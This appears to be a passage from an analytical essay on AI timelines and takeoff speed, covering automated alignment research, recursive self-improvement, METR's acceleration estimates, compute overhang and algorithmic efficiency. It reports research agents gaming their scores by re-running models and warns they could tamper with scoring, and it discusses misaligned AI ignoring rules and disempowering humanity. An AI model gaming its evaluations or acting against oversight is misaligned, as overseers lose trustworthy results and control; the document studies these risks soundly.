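Many definitions of existential catastrophe would include permanent rule by a tiny group. Under those definitions, less time to prepare raises the risk of AI takeover more clearly than it raises the total risk.

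### Research done close to AGI

Alignment research may be more useful shortly before AGI than years earlier. Early research may concern the wrong kind of system, whereas later researchers can experiment on systems close to AGI. McAleese also makes this point, and adds that more capable models may be easier to work with because they understand instructions better.

Suppose there are ten years until AGI, and each year's research is worth twice as much as the previous year's. If researchers lose the first five years, they lose about 3% of the total value. If they lose the last five, they lose 97%. The doubling is invented and probably too steep, but with a gentler rise it would still matter which years a surprise removes.

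Faster-than-expected progress can remove either kind of preparation time. If this year's models are as good as researchers expected models to be in three years, researchers can start the most relevant experiments three years early, and the time they lose is three years with weaker, less informative systems. But if progress continues at the new speed, the period between nearly dangerous AI and dangerous AI will also be shorter, and that is the most harmful time to lose. One participant in an online debate about timelines similarly argued that deliberate slowdowns do much more good just before the dangerous stage than several years earlier.

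Laws and institutions gain less from such late work. Clearer evidence might well persuade a legislature to start on a law, but the legislature still can't pass a good one in a month.

### AI that does alignment research

The most hopeful reply is that faster AI progress will also supply extra researchers, in the form of AI models. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) examines whether these models, which already help to build their successors, can speed up alignment work as well. Someone replying to the exchange about Christiano's timelines agreed that there would be fewer warning shots but expected AI to take over much of alignment research, for almost the same reasons that it would take over capabilities research.

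*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested this on ten known faults of language models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules). For each fault, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a way of training the fault out of a small open model, tried it using about half an hour of computing time, saw the score and tried again. The score combined three to five tests and measured what share of the gap between the original model and a perfect result the method closed. The researchers rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities and hid one further test from the agents.

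Anthropic reports that the agents closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. In all ten cases, the leading method also improved the model's result on the hidden test, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues also gave 28 experienced safety researchers up to eight hours each to propose methods for the same tests. On all seven faults the researchers chose to work on, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and did so after 6.4 hours on average. The agents cost about $4 an hour and the researchers $150. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck probably helped.

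A smaller experiment was closer to the situation that matters for AGI, in which a weaker AI has to align a stronger one. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 5 align an early version of Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model that had not yet received most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap on a simulated audit of the model's behaviour. The version Anthropic released after full training had closed 72%.

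These results are good evidence that AI can speed up the part of alignment research that can be done in parallel, where each fault has a test that quickly returns a score. They are weaker evidence about the rest, partly because a fault that nobody has noticed has no test. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the improvements survive further reinforcement learning, which could undo them. They caught the agents cheating with 39 of 1,601 methods, mostly by re-running the same model to get a luckier score, but none of these methods became a reported result. The researchers warn that an agent trying harder to win could tamper with the scoring itself.

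Some faults may appear only when an AI works on a task for days, so each experiment would be slow however many agents are available. Chen and colleagues therefore think alignment may improve more slowly than capability, because developers get feedback on capability more easily.

If AI speeds up alignment research as well as progress towards AGI, the relative speedup matters more than the size of either. Suppose AI triples the pace of progress towards AGI but only doubles the pace of alignment research. By the time AGI arrives, researchers will have done a third less alignment work than they would have done without AI's help. If AI speeds up both equally, they will have done just as much, and the lost time will mainly be a problem for the people writing laws and negotiating treaties.

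## Does fast progress now mean a faster takeoff later?

People will also have some time to prepare during takeoff, after AGI arrives, when researchers will be working with the systems they need to control. In a ten-year takeoff, they could study each generation of AI before anyone builds the next, and an accident in the third year could lead to a law by the fifth. In a three-month takeoff, a company would have to rely on the safety methods it already had.

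Takeoff speed also affects how much power a small lead brings. In a Planned Obsolescence essay, Cotra suggests measuring takeoff speed by progress in physical technology, such as batteries and robotics. The measure is how many years of progress, at the old human pace, these fields make in each calendar year once AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers. People who expect a fast takeoff think AI will improve itself far beyond human ability within months and then quickly invent things that would have taken people centuries. People who expect a slow one think AI must first automate chip factories and the rest of its supply chain, so the same change takes years. Many who doubt that AI is very dangerous expect research to go only modestly faster. If a six-month lead in AI brings centuries of weapons development, a country or a misaligned AI with that lead could probably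 overpower everyone else.

The speed of progress before AGI and the speed after it are separate quantities. A forecaster could expect AGI in 2030 followed by twenty years of gradual improvement, or AGI in 2060 followed by a takeoff of a few weeks. A surprisingly capable model this year is direct evidence only about the speed before AGI. Some people argue that it is also an early sign of a process that will make takeoff fast. Others argue that fast progress uses up gains that would otherwise arrive all at once later, which makes takeoff slower.

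In *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten thinks the probability of doom differs by 20 percentage points between a very good alignment team with plenty of compute and years to work, and a mediocre team rushed by its company. Takeoff speed affects how long a team has to work but not how talented it is, so his estimate suggests that a fast takeoff probably adds less than 20 points to the risk.

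### How AI speeds up AI research

The main reason to expect a fast takeoff is that AI will do AI research. If it already does some, and progress is speeding up as a result, people may be seeing the start of the process that would drive takeoff. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, break this process into steps:

1. Researchers find a better algorithm, which lets them train a more capable model with the same compute.
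2. The more capable model helps them write code and run experiments, so they find the next improvement sooner.
3. That improvement makes the next model more capable again, and the cycle repeats.

Each discovery usually makes the next one harder to find, because researchers find the easy ideas first. When AI helps with AI research, progress speeds up only if that help outweighs the growing difficulty.

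Cunningham and colleagues measure both effects as elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. The strength of the whole loop is then:

strength = effect of past discoveries on new ones + (effect of AI ability on new discoveries × effect of better algorithms on AI ability)

If the strength is above 1, progress accelerates without any extra people or compute. At exactly 1, it continues at a steady percentage rate, and below 1, that rate falls unless companies keep adding researchers or chips. The threshold is 1 because the growth rate is the flow of new discoveries divided by the stock of past ones, so it rises only if the flow grows by a larger percentage than the stock.

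Suppose that a 1% larger stock of discoveries would by itself speed up new discoveries by 0.5%, that 1% better algorithms make AI 0.8% more capable, and that 1% more capable AI speeds up discoveries by 0.4%. The feedback loop's strength is then 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.8, or 0.82. Each time algorithms become twice as efficient, discoveries come 1.77 times as fast, but the stock has doubled, so its growth rate falls by about 12%. If AI were twice as useful to researchers (0.8 instead of 0.4), the strength would be 1.14 and each doubling would raise the growth rate by about 10%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a fairly small change in AI's usefulness could turn a fading loop into an accelerating one.

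Even a loop that passes the threshold may not stay above it. Research might come to depend on things AI cannot supply, such as human judgement about which ideas are worth trying, compute for experiments, or good training data. This is why Cunningham and colleagues reject the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 claim that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adds another limit, the delay before a more capable model makes researchers more productive. If developers take six months to finish a model, test it and build it into their work, the loop can complete only about two cycles a year, however strong it is.

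People often call the loop "recursive self-improvement", but they mean different things by it. Two of the economists observe in a research note for METR (2026) that some writers use the term for any feedback from AI to AI research, and others only for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for research with no human involvement. A company can therefore truthfully announce that recursive self-improvement has begun without being close to a fast takeoff.

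### Is AI research accelerating?

The best-known public measure of AI progress is METR's time horizon, the length of the software tasks that AI completes about half the time. For years it doubled roughly every seven months, or grew a little more than threefold a year. METR's January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. A forum essay, *METR Time Horizons*, puts the recent pace at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every three and a half months.

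METR's time horizon measure has become less reliable as AI has improved. In March METR corrected its method, which cut the values for recent models by up to 20%. It also warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, a level Anthropic's Mythos model reached in the spring. The measure is therefore good evidence that progress sped up after 2023, but poor evidence about whether it sped up further in 2026.

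We also can't tell from the pace of progress what is causing it. The forum essay predicted that progress would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute spending. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for good outcomes. A developer that uses 1% of its compute for this can raise that share tenfold almost at once, but one that already uses half cannot. If scaling up reinforcement learning explains the recent speed, the gain happens only once and is of little use for forecasting takeoff. If AI's help with research explains it, that help will continue during takeoff and will probably be greater.

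Companies have better evidence about the cause. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made those ratings, and people still supervised the work. Despite Claude's larger role, the company found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress.

METR has since reached a different conclusion. From 12 August to 29 October it examined Anthropic's data on training, compute and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's full range as 1.3 to 3 times. The central figure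 comes mainly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one number. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. If the pace went from 1 to 2, AI added about 0.8, and without AI Anthropic would be working at roughly 1.2 times its old pace. Staff who used the newest internal model reported in informal polls that they were around 12 times as productive. METR gives those answers very little weight, partly because the company may not speed up as much as its individual staff do. A researcher who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait just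 as long for an experiment to finish.

The index covers tasks that are easy to grade, so it may exaggerate how much Anthropic's models have improved at messier work. Growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and Salvaggio (*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026) points out that the company planned to go public two weeks later, at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. METR takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it free use of their models (NDTV, *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but says the details could help other developers go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating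 AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

The redactions matter because outsiders cannot see the acceleration clearly in released models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, says that the unreleased models rule out the view that there was one jump, with Mythos, and no change in the rate of progress, though someone looking only at public models could defend it. He adds that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, so METR's estimate surprised at least one well-informed forecaster.

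OpenAI's figures are also mixed. In September it announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) covers a later report, from 18 November, in which the estimated success rate of OpenAI's agents rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI warns that researchers may have become better at choosing what to delegate. The agents could monitor training runs on their own 79% of the time, but succeeded at only 25% of coding tasks for the systems that run finished models.

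The report also covers human judgement, one of the most likely bottlenecks. OpenAI's pre-training researchers credited people with every core idea in GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they worked out some ideas in conversation with the company's coding agent. One said that his main idea began to work well only after the agent suggested a change. Researchers who worked on later stages of training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

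### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

Using data available in September, Cunningham and colleagues roughly calculated that the loop would sustain itself if each one-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimated the actual figure at about 9%, based on engineers' reported gains since the launch of coding agents. Over a ten-point rise, productivity would grow to about 2.4 times its original level at 9% per point, compared with about 4 times at 15%. The loop therefore seemed too weak to sustain itself, though they also found evidence that it was getting stronger.

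METR's later finding is compatible with this. AI can double a company's pace while the strength of the loop is still below 1, because the company keeps adding compute from outside the loop. Each year's extra compute produces a better model, which speeds up research. If the extra compute stopped, the speedup would gradually fade. A takeoff in which AI advances far without many more chips needs a stronger loop than anyone has yet demonstrated. Wen (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, reaches a similar judgement from published experiments, in which AI systems have sometimes improved how they produce later improvements, but not at a reliably accelerating rate.

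METR's note lists reasons an acceleration might not last, such as shortages of data or compute, but the two economists find none of them overwhelming and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. In its November assessment, METR saw no major bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in that conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the work.

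Suppose a forecaster gave a 25% chance that takeoff would last less than a year, and thinks a result like METR's is twice as likely in that case as otherwise. By Bayes' rule, the odds of such a takeoff rise from 1:3 to 2:3, and its probability rises to 40%. If a fast takeoff adds no more to the risk of catastrophe than the 20 percentage points Alexander's figures allow, the forecaster's overall risk estimate should rise by no more than 3 points. A forecaster who already expected Anthropic's pace to double this year should update less.

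### Altman's case for starting early

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, argued in 2023 that the safest combination is "short timelines and slow takeoff speeds". He thought an early AGI would make it easier for developers to coordinate. He also thought it would probably lead to a slower takeoff because there would be less compute overhang (spare computing power that could allow a sudden jump once someone used it). On this view, fast progress now could be reassuring.

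Two outside researchers, Rose Hadshar and Alex Lintz, wrote the strongest version of the argument they could, without fully accepting it. They reasoned that a slow takeoff without sudden jumps is safer because each generation of AI can help align the next and governments have time to react. They gave two reasons to think such a takeoff is more likely if AGI comes soon. First, only a handful of companies were near the frontier, all Western and unusually concerned about safety, and their huge computing needs made them easy to identify. Second, developers had relatively little spare compute. Hadshar and Lintz also argued that a month during takeoff is worth more than a month before it, because researchers and lawmakers can then respond to real systems.

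Hadshar and Lintz conceded that a long wait followed by an equally slow takeoff would be even safer, since it would give people time both before and during takeoff. The argument therefore depends on an early start slowing takeoff by enough to make up for the lost time. One participant in the debate calculated that losing a year now to gain half a year later breaks even if later years are worth twice as much. If hurrying loses 12 months and lengthens takeoff by only three, time during takeoff has to be worth four times as much. The greater value of late research gives some reason to accept losing more time than is gained, but only if takeoff gets longer.

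Events in 2026 tested the claim that a few cautious companies could coordinate. In September Amodei called on the industry to slow down, and the Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump did not. Thirty companies in several rival countries would probably not have agreed so quickly. The small number of companies made agreement easier, but it has not yet led to a slowdown that outsiders can measure. METR's October estimate shows no sign that even Anthropic's own models were improving more slowly.

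### Two meanings of compute overhang

Altman's critics noticed that people use "compute overhang" in two ways. In one sense, it is how much more compute developers could use if someone discovered how to build AGI. An early AGI would leave a large overhang in this sense, because companies would not yet have spent all they could on chips and could scale up quickly once they knew it worked. Altman's argument depends on an early AGI leaving a small overhang.

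In the other sense, overhang is the room for improvement between the first, inefficient AGI and the much more efficient designs that AI could soon help find. Shorter timelines may increase this overhang, because an AGI built early will probably rely on cruder algorithms and more brute force. That would leave more room for better algorithms, even if there are fewer chips to run them on. The participant who drew the distinction thought that shorter timelines clearly reduce this overhang, but that conclusion seems hasty.

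More charitably, Altman may have been comparing early AGI with AGI built after a pause. If everyone stopped AI research for ten years while chips kept getting cheaper, someone could build AGI on a small cluster and improve it very quickly. That may be a good objection to certain pauses. But a forecaster who learns that progress is faster than expected is comparing early AGI with AGI that takes ten more years of continuous work, with developers using new chips as they become available. The pause argument doesn't show that early AGI would have the slower takeoff in that comparison.

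The forum post *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* models the disagreement mathematically. It treats AI ability as the sum of the logarithms of training spending, hardware efficiency and software efficiency. Takeoff begins when the sum reaches a fixed level. If companies spend more early, they reach that level with less software progress, so more software gains remain for AI to find quickly during takeoff.

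In the model, extra spending also lets a developer run more copies of its finished AI as researchers, because it can run them on the larger supercomputer it used for training. A hundredfold increase in investment allows about ten times as many copies. If companies use up their unspent capacity for investment three times faster, the maximum speed of takeoff rises by about a tenth without this effect and more than doubles with it. The post's parameters are partly arbitrary and its model is meant to be illustrative, so the direction of the result is more informative than its size.

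The same model implies that AGI could have a softer takeoff if it arrives early for other reasons, such as a software breakthrough on a small supercomputer. So the source of the surprise matters, and news of a spending boom is more worrying than Altman's argument suggests. A reply to the post says the post underrates the benefit of spending quickly, because the supply of AI chips keeps growing and early spending leaves less time for unused chips to accumulate. That is a fair correction for anyone choosing how fast to spend, but it holds only if the supply of chips grows at the same rate whatever AI companies do.

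### More chips, and who can choose

Altman's own plans raise doubts about that assumption. After making his argument, he sought enormous sums, by some accounts $7 trillion, to build chip factories. Critics pointed out that if a chip shortage keeps takeoff slow, building factories would remove that limit.

One defender replied with an imaginary world in which investors ignore AI for 20 years while the cost of compute halves every two or three years. By then compute is 256 times cheaper, and $7 trillion worth of hardware costs about $27 billion, so someone could suddenly build a dangerous AI for relatively little money. If AI companies instead use chips as soon as factories make them, developers see problems appear gradually. A critic answered that investors are already funding AI, so the right comparison is between today's AI industry with Altman's factories and the same industry without them.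 More factories would mean more chips when AGI arrives, and so probably a faster takeoff.

The same critic offered two thought experiments against the idea that hurrying generally slows takeoff. If a century of scientific and economic progress happened overnight, AGI would appear tomorrow and takeoff would last about a day. If everyone on Earth slept for 20 years and then resumed work, AGI would come 20 years later but takeoff would last just as long. The effect therefore depends on which input arrives early. Producing more of whatever limits AI now, such as chips, tends to shorten takeoff, while using up what already exists may lengthen it.

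Another objection is that companies can't choose slow takeoff, because takeoff speed is mostly a property of the technology. This weakens Altman's argument as advice to a company, which can bring AGI forward more easily than it can lengthen takeoff. It matters less to a forecaster, who only needs to know whether early AGI and slow takeoff tend to go together. The objection is also too strong if governments or a group of developers could control the pace, because technical limits set only the maximum speed and they could choose to go much more slowly.

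### Davidson's model of takeoff

Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, built a more detailed model in 2023. He defined takeoff as the time between AI that could readily do 20% of the world's cognitive tasks and AI that could do all of them. He measured progress in effective compute, which counts both more chips and better algorithms, since either lets a developer train a more capable model. Takeoff lasts as long as effective compute takes to grow from the amount needed for the weaker AI to the amount needed for the stronger one.

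Davidson's best guess was that the stronger AI needs 10,000 times as much effective compute. He expected effective compute to grow at least fivefold a year during takeoff, and perhaps as much as a hundredfold. Crossing the gap would take 5.7 years at a steady fivefold a year, or two years at a hundredfold.

AI's help with research is one reason for the wide range. Davidson expected that by the time AI could do a fifth of all cognitive tasks, it would have sped up AI research by about 1.3 times on a conservative estimate and 1.8 times on an aggressive one. In his simulations, automation made takeoff about 2.5 times shorter. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling at Anthropic, as METR guesses, the current effect is close to Davidson's aggressive figure. If AI can already do a fifth of cognitive tasks, it is speeding up AI research roughly on his schedule. If it can do much less, the speedup has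 come earlier than he expected, which would point to a shorter takeoff.

His model also bears directly on Altman's argument. The table shows his probabilities for the length of takeoff, assuming AGI arrives by 2100, under two estimates of how much computation it would take to train AGI with 2020 algorithms.

| Takeoff shorter than | AGI needs about 10^36 calculations | AGI needs about 10^31 calculations |
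|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 25% | 40% |
| 3 years | 50% | 70% |
| 10 years | 80% | 90% |

A lower requirement for building AGI makes it arrive sooner and also makes takeoff faster. Much of recent progress has come from devoting a larger share of the world's chips to AI. If AGI is hard to build and arrives late, developers may already be using most of those chips, and hardware may be approaching its physical limits, so progress slows during takeoff. If AGI is easy to build, developers can still increase their spending severalfold during takeoff. Davidson described his probabilities as unstable and estimated them before the recent data on AI research existed, but they weigh against the idea that short timelines suggest a slow takeoff.

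### Slow adoption as a brake

Takeoff might still be slow in practice if the economy takes a long time to adopt AI. In *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement*, the blogger technologik distinguishes faster model improvement from wider economic effects, and suspects that better AI will remove fewer obstacles to adoption than people often assume. Businesses need to reorganise their work, regulators need to approve new uses, and employees may resist.

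Alexander defines AGI as AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gives an even chance that it will take more than ten years after AGI for AI to actually do half of them. Personal computers took about 20 years to spread through most jobs that needed them. But he also gives an even chance that AI will outperform the top human geniuses in 90% of fields within four years of AGI. So in most of the futures he imagines, AI becomes superhuman before human-level AI has finished spreading.

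Slow adoption limits some dangers more than others. A misaligned AI that runs few factories, weapons or government offices has fewer ways to do harm, and people have more chance to stop it. Alexander gives an even chance that people could still stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them ten years after AGI. But AI companies can use their models for AI research before the rest of the economy adopts them. METR's estimate was based on models that Anthropic had not released. The loop could run at full speed inside a few companies while productivity statistics hardly changed.

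Davidson thought AI would take about three years to go from being able to do a fifth of economic tasks to being able to do nearly all of them. If the AI was aligned, he thought the same change in its actual use would take about ten years. He expected the effects of misaligned AI to grow faster than its abilities, with a sudden jump once AI systems began acting together and ignoring the rules that had held them back. He gave a 15% chance that AI would be adding less than $3 trillion a year to the world economy when it first became able to disempower humanity. In that case, slow adoption would have removed one warning sign, a large economic impact, without preventing the danger.

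### Observations that would settle the question

Some of the evidence that would favour one argument over the other could appear before AGI does.

| What to watch | Favours a faster takeoff | Favours a slower takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in research productivity per point on the Epoch index | Rises past 15% | Stays near 9% or falls |
| Pace of progress when growth in training compute slows | Holds up | Slows with it |
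| Origin of the main research ideas | More of them come from AI | People remain the source, and agents wait for them |
| Share of the world's AI chips in the largest training runs as AGI approaches | Small, so developers can scale up quickly | Large, so little spare capacity remains |
| Gains from better algorithms as AI nears human level | Grow larger | Shrink as easy improvements run out |

A slowdown in training compute would be especially informative because it would show whether the loop sustains itself or depends on companies buying more chips every year. If progress held up through two years of flat compute, Altman's argument would be much weaker, since there would be little reason to think that using up chips early protects anyone. If progress stalled, it would be reasonable to assign a lower probability to a very fast takeoff, even if AGI still seemed close.

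Only the chip share is at all easy for outsiders to estimate. Cunningham and colleagues list the figures that AI companies could publish without giving away their methods, including how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people and compute, and what share of technical advances comes from AI.

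## Does it matter whether gains come from computing power or from algorithms?

When a new model is better than forecasters expected, its developer may have used more computing power to train it, or found a way to get more out of the same amount. Test scores look the same either way, but the two kinds of surprise affect the risk differently. Only a few companies can afford the largest training runs, whereas a better method eventually makes everyone's training runs more productive.

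### Effective compute

Effective compute, which Davidson used to measure progress in his model of takeoff, is the product of two factors:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency multiplier

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). The multiplier is how many times more operations a developer would need to train an equally capable model with an older reference method.

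Suppose a company trained last year's model with 10 units of compute and trains this year's with 40, using methods that need only a third as many operations for the same result. Its effective compute is 40 × 3, or 120 units, 12 times last year's. Someone who saw only the finished model could not tell whether the company had done this, used last year's methods with 120 units, or used 10 units with methods 12 times as efficient.

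Many people call growth in the multiplier "algorithmic progress". *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay by Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, calls this a misnomer because much of the growth probably comes from better training data.

Even a company with complete records could not always separate gains from computing power and gains from algorithms, because some algorithms help more at larger scale. Epoch AI cites experiments in which the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extending the trend would make it more than 20,000 times as efficient at 10^23 FLOP, but the experiments stopped about five orders of magnitude short of that.

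The share of a gain credited to algorithms can depend on the order in which changes are made. Suppose a new design is 4 times as efficient as the old one at a company's present scale and 16 times as efficient at ten times that scale. If the company adopts the design and uses ten times as much compute, its effective compute rises 160-fold. If it changes the design first, the design contributes a factor of 4 and the extra compute a factor of 40. If it adds the compute first, the compute contributes a factor of 10 and the design a factor of 16. Capability tends to rise with the logarithm of compute, and on that scale the design accounts for 27% of the gain in the first case and 55% in the second, though the final model is the same.

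Distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one, causes a similar problem. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities while using about 3% of the compute. Researchers usually don't count the compute used to train the larger model, so a gain that depended on a lot of compute seems to come from a better method.

### Estimates of algorithmic progress

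Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single capability scale, an earlier version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. They then separated compute from methods with this equation:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k measures how much extra compute helps when the methods stay the same, and b measures the quality of the methods. The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models in each family share methods and data but differ in size. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. Matching one year's rise in b with compute alone would take exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6, times as much compute. So the compute needed for a given capability has been falling about sixfold a year.

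The capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year. Better methods supplied slightly more than half of this, and extra compute supplied the rest. However, the contribution from methods could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5 units, or about a fifth to nine-tenths of the total. Most of this uncertainty comes from the estimate of k, which rests on only 12 models. The Llama 2 family implies a fourfold efficiency gain each year, while Llama 3.1 implies a twentyfold gain.

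| Source | What it estimates | Yearly efficiency gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Gains among the most capable models | 6× | 1–50× |
| Ho and colleagues | Gains among the models with the best methods | 9× | 3–40× |
| Epoch AI | The essay's overall guess for all of training | 10× | 2–50× |

These figures come from different methods and all indicate that efficiency improves several-fold a year, but none is precise enough to show whether one year's progress was unusual. A forecaster whose range for normal progress runs from 2× to 50× would barely be surprised by a year of 15×.

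### Matching an old model and beating the best one

Developers can match an existing model far more cheaply than they can build a better one. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, estimates how fast the training compute needed to match a given score falls. For each of a series of scores on a test index, the analysis finds the models that reached the score with less training compute than any earlier model. It then fits a line to show how fast this minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. The median rate was 16-fold a year, and an average that gave more weight to scores with more data was about 60-fold. MIRI's overall estimate is 20-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200.

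The lines for individual scores range from about 2-fold to about 30,000-fold a year. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the Epoch paper, considered this spread a sign that the method is unreliable. He also argued that developers of later models are more likely to have tuned them to the tests. But he agreed that the older estimate of threefold a year, which covered only the first stage of training, is too low for catch-up. He predicted that the compute needed to match one Chinese model would fall about 13-fold in a year, while MIRI predicted 20-fold, so their practical disagreement is small.

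Catching up is faster than advancing the frontier, partly because followers can train on the leader's outputs (distillation) and know that the result is possible. Distillation can't take the leader any further, because nobody has a better model to copy. A surprisingly cheap imitation, such as DeepSeek's R1 model in 2025, is therefore strong evidence about how fast capabilities spread but weaker evidence about how soon AGI will arrive.

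Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in a model that costs $1 billion to train. If the cost of matching it falls threefold a year, it drops below $1 million after 6.3 years. At sixfold a year this takes 3.9 years, and at twentyfold it takes 2.3. Cheaper chips would shorten these times, while the need for skilled staff and good data would lengthen them. Many people won't have to train anything, because developers release some models for anyone to download. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* estimates that frontier capabilities are likely to be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year.

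### Why efficiency also helps the largest developers

Better methods help the largest developers as well as small ones trying to catch up. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe two effects of better methods and cheaper chips. The access effect is that a given capability costs less, so more people can reach it. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that any given budget, including the largest, buys a better model.

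If a company with 100 units of compute and a university with 1 both become ten times as efficient, the university can do what previously took 10 units, and the company can do what previously took 1,000. Nobody has worked at the company's new level before, so the company will be the first to meet any new danger there. With the average k that Ho and colleagues estimated, a hundredfold lead in compute is worth about 17 months of frontier progress if both sides have equally good methods.

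In practice, some developers have better methods than others. Large developers hire many of the best researchers and keep their findings private. OpenAI, for example, published the details of GPT-2's design in 2019 but almost none of GPT-4's in 2023. Large developers also raise their budgets faster than anyone else, so they benefit most from methods that work best at large scale.

This order of events gives governments and large developers some time to prepare. Pilz and colleagues suggest that a leading company could use its better models to find and fix security flaws before people with weaker models exploit them. The advantage may not help in biology, where even a very capable model might fail to find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a weaker one.

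Unexpected progress in algorithms improves the most capable AI systems and increases the number of people who can build systems nearly as good. Unexpected progress from a company spending more on chips improves only the most capable systems at first, and the capability spreads later, as methods and hardware improve.

### What regulators can see and limit

Several governments use training compute to decide which models need supervision. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train. A US executive order, no longer in force, required companies to report models above 10^26 FLOP, and a California law uses a threshold that combines compute with revenue. Regulators like compute because companies can measure it before they finish a model, and very large training runs need a lot of chips and electricity, which are hard to hide.

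Algorithmic efficiency is much harder to observe than computing power. If it improves sixfold a year, matching a model trained today with 10^25 FLOP will take only about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP next year, well under the European threshold. To keep supervising models of that capability, legislators would have to divide the threshold by six every year, and would soon be regulating a large number of small developers. A fixed threshold can still cover the most capable models as long as the leading developers also use the most compute. Pilz and colleagues conclude that supervising the largest developers can address the most severe risks, at least for a time.

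Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI concentrated on post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text, and applied it to a smaller model. GPT-5 was still more capable, so a regulator who ranked the two by training compute would probably have put them in the wrong order. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP if OpenAI had kept making each model about a hundred times larger.

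### How long each kind of progress can last

Growth in compute will run into limits of money and electricity. Training compute for large language models grew about fivefold a year from 2020 to 2024, while the computing power that a dollar buys has doubled about every two years. To keep up the fivefold growth, a company would have to spend about 3.5 times as much each year, so a $1 billion training run would become a $44 billion one after three years. A company that spends faster than forecasters expected reaches these limits earlier, so some of the unexpected progress would otherwise have come later.

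Algorithmic progress has no obvious limit of this kind, and AI can contribute to it. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* warns that if AI can keep improving its own software, a chip shortage will not hold back progress, and safeguards could quickly become inadequate.

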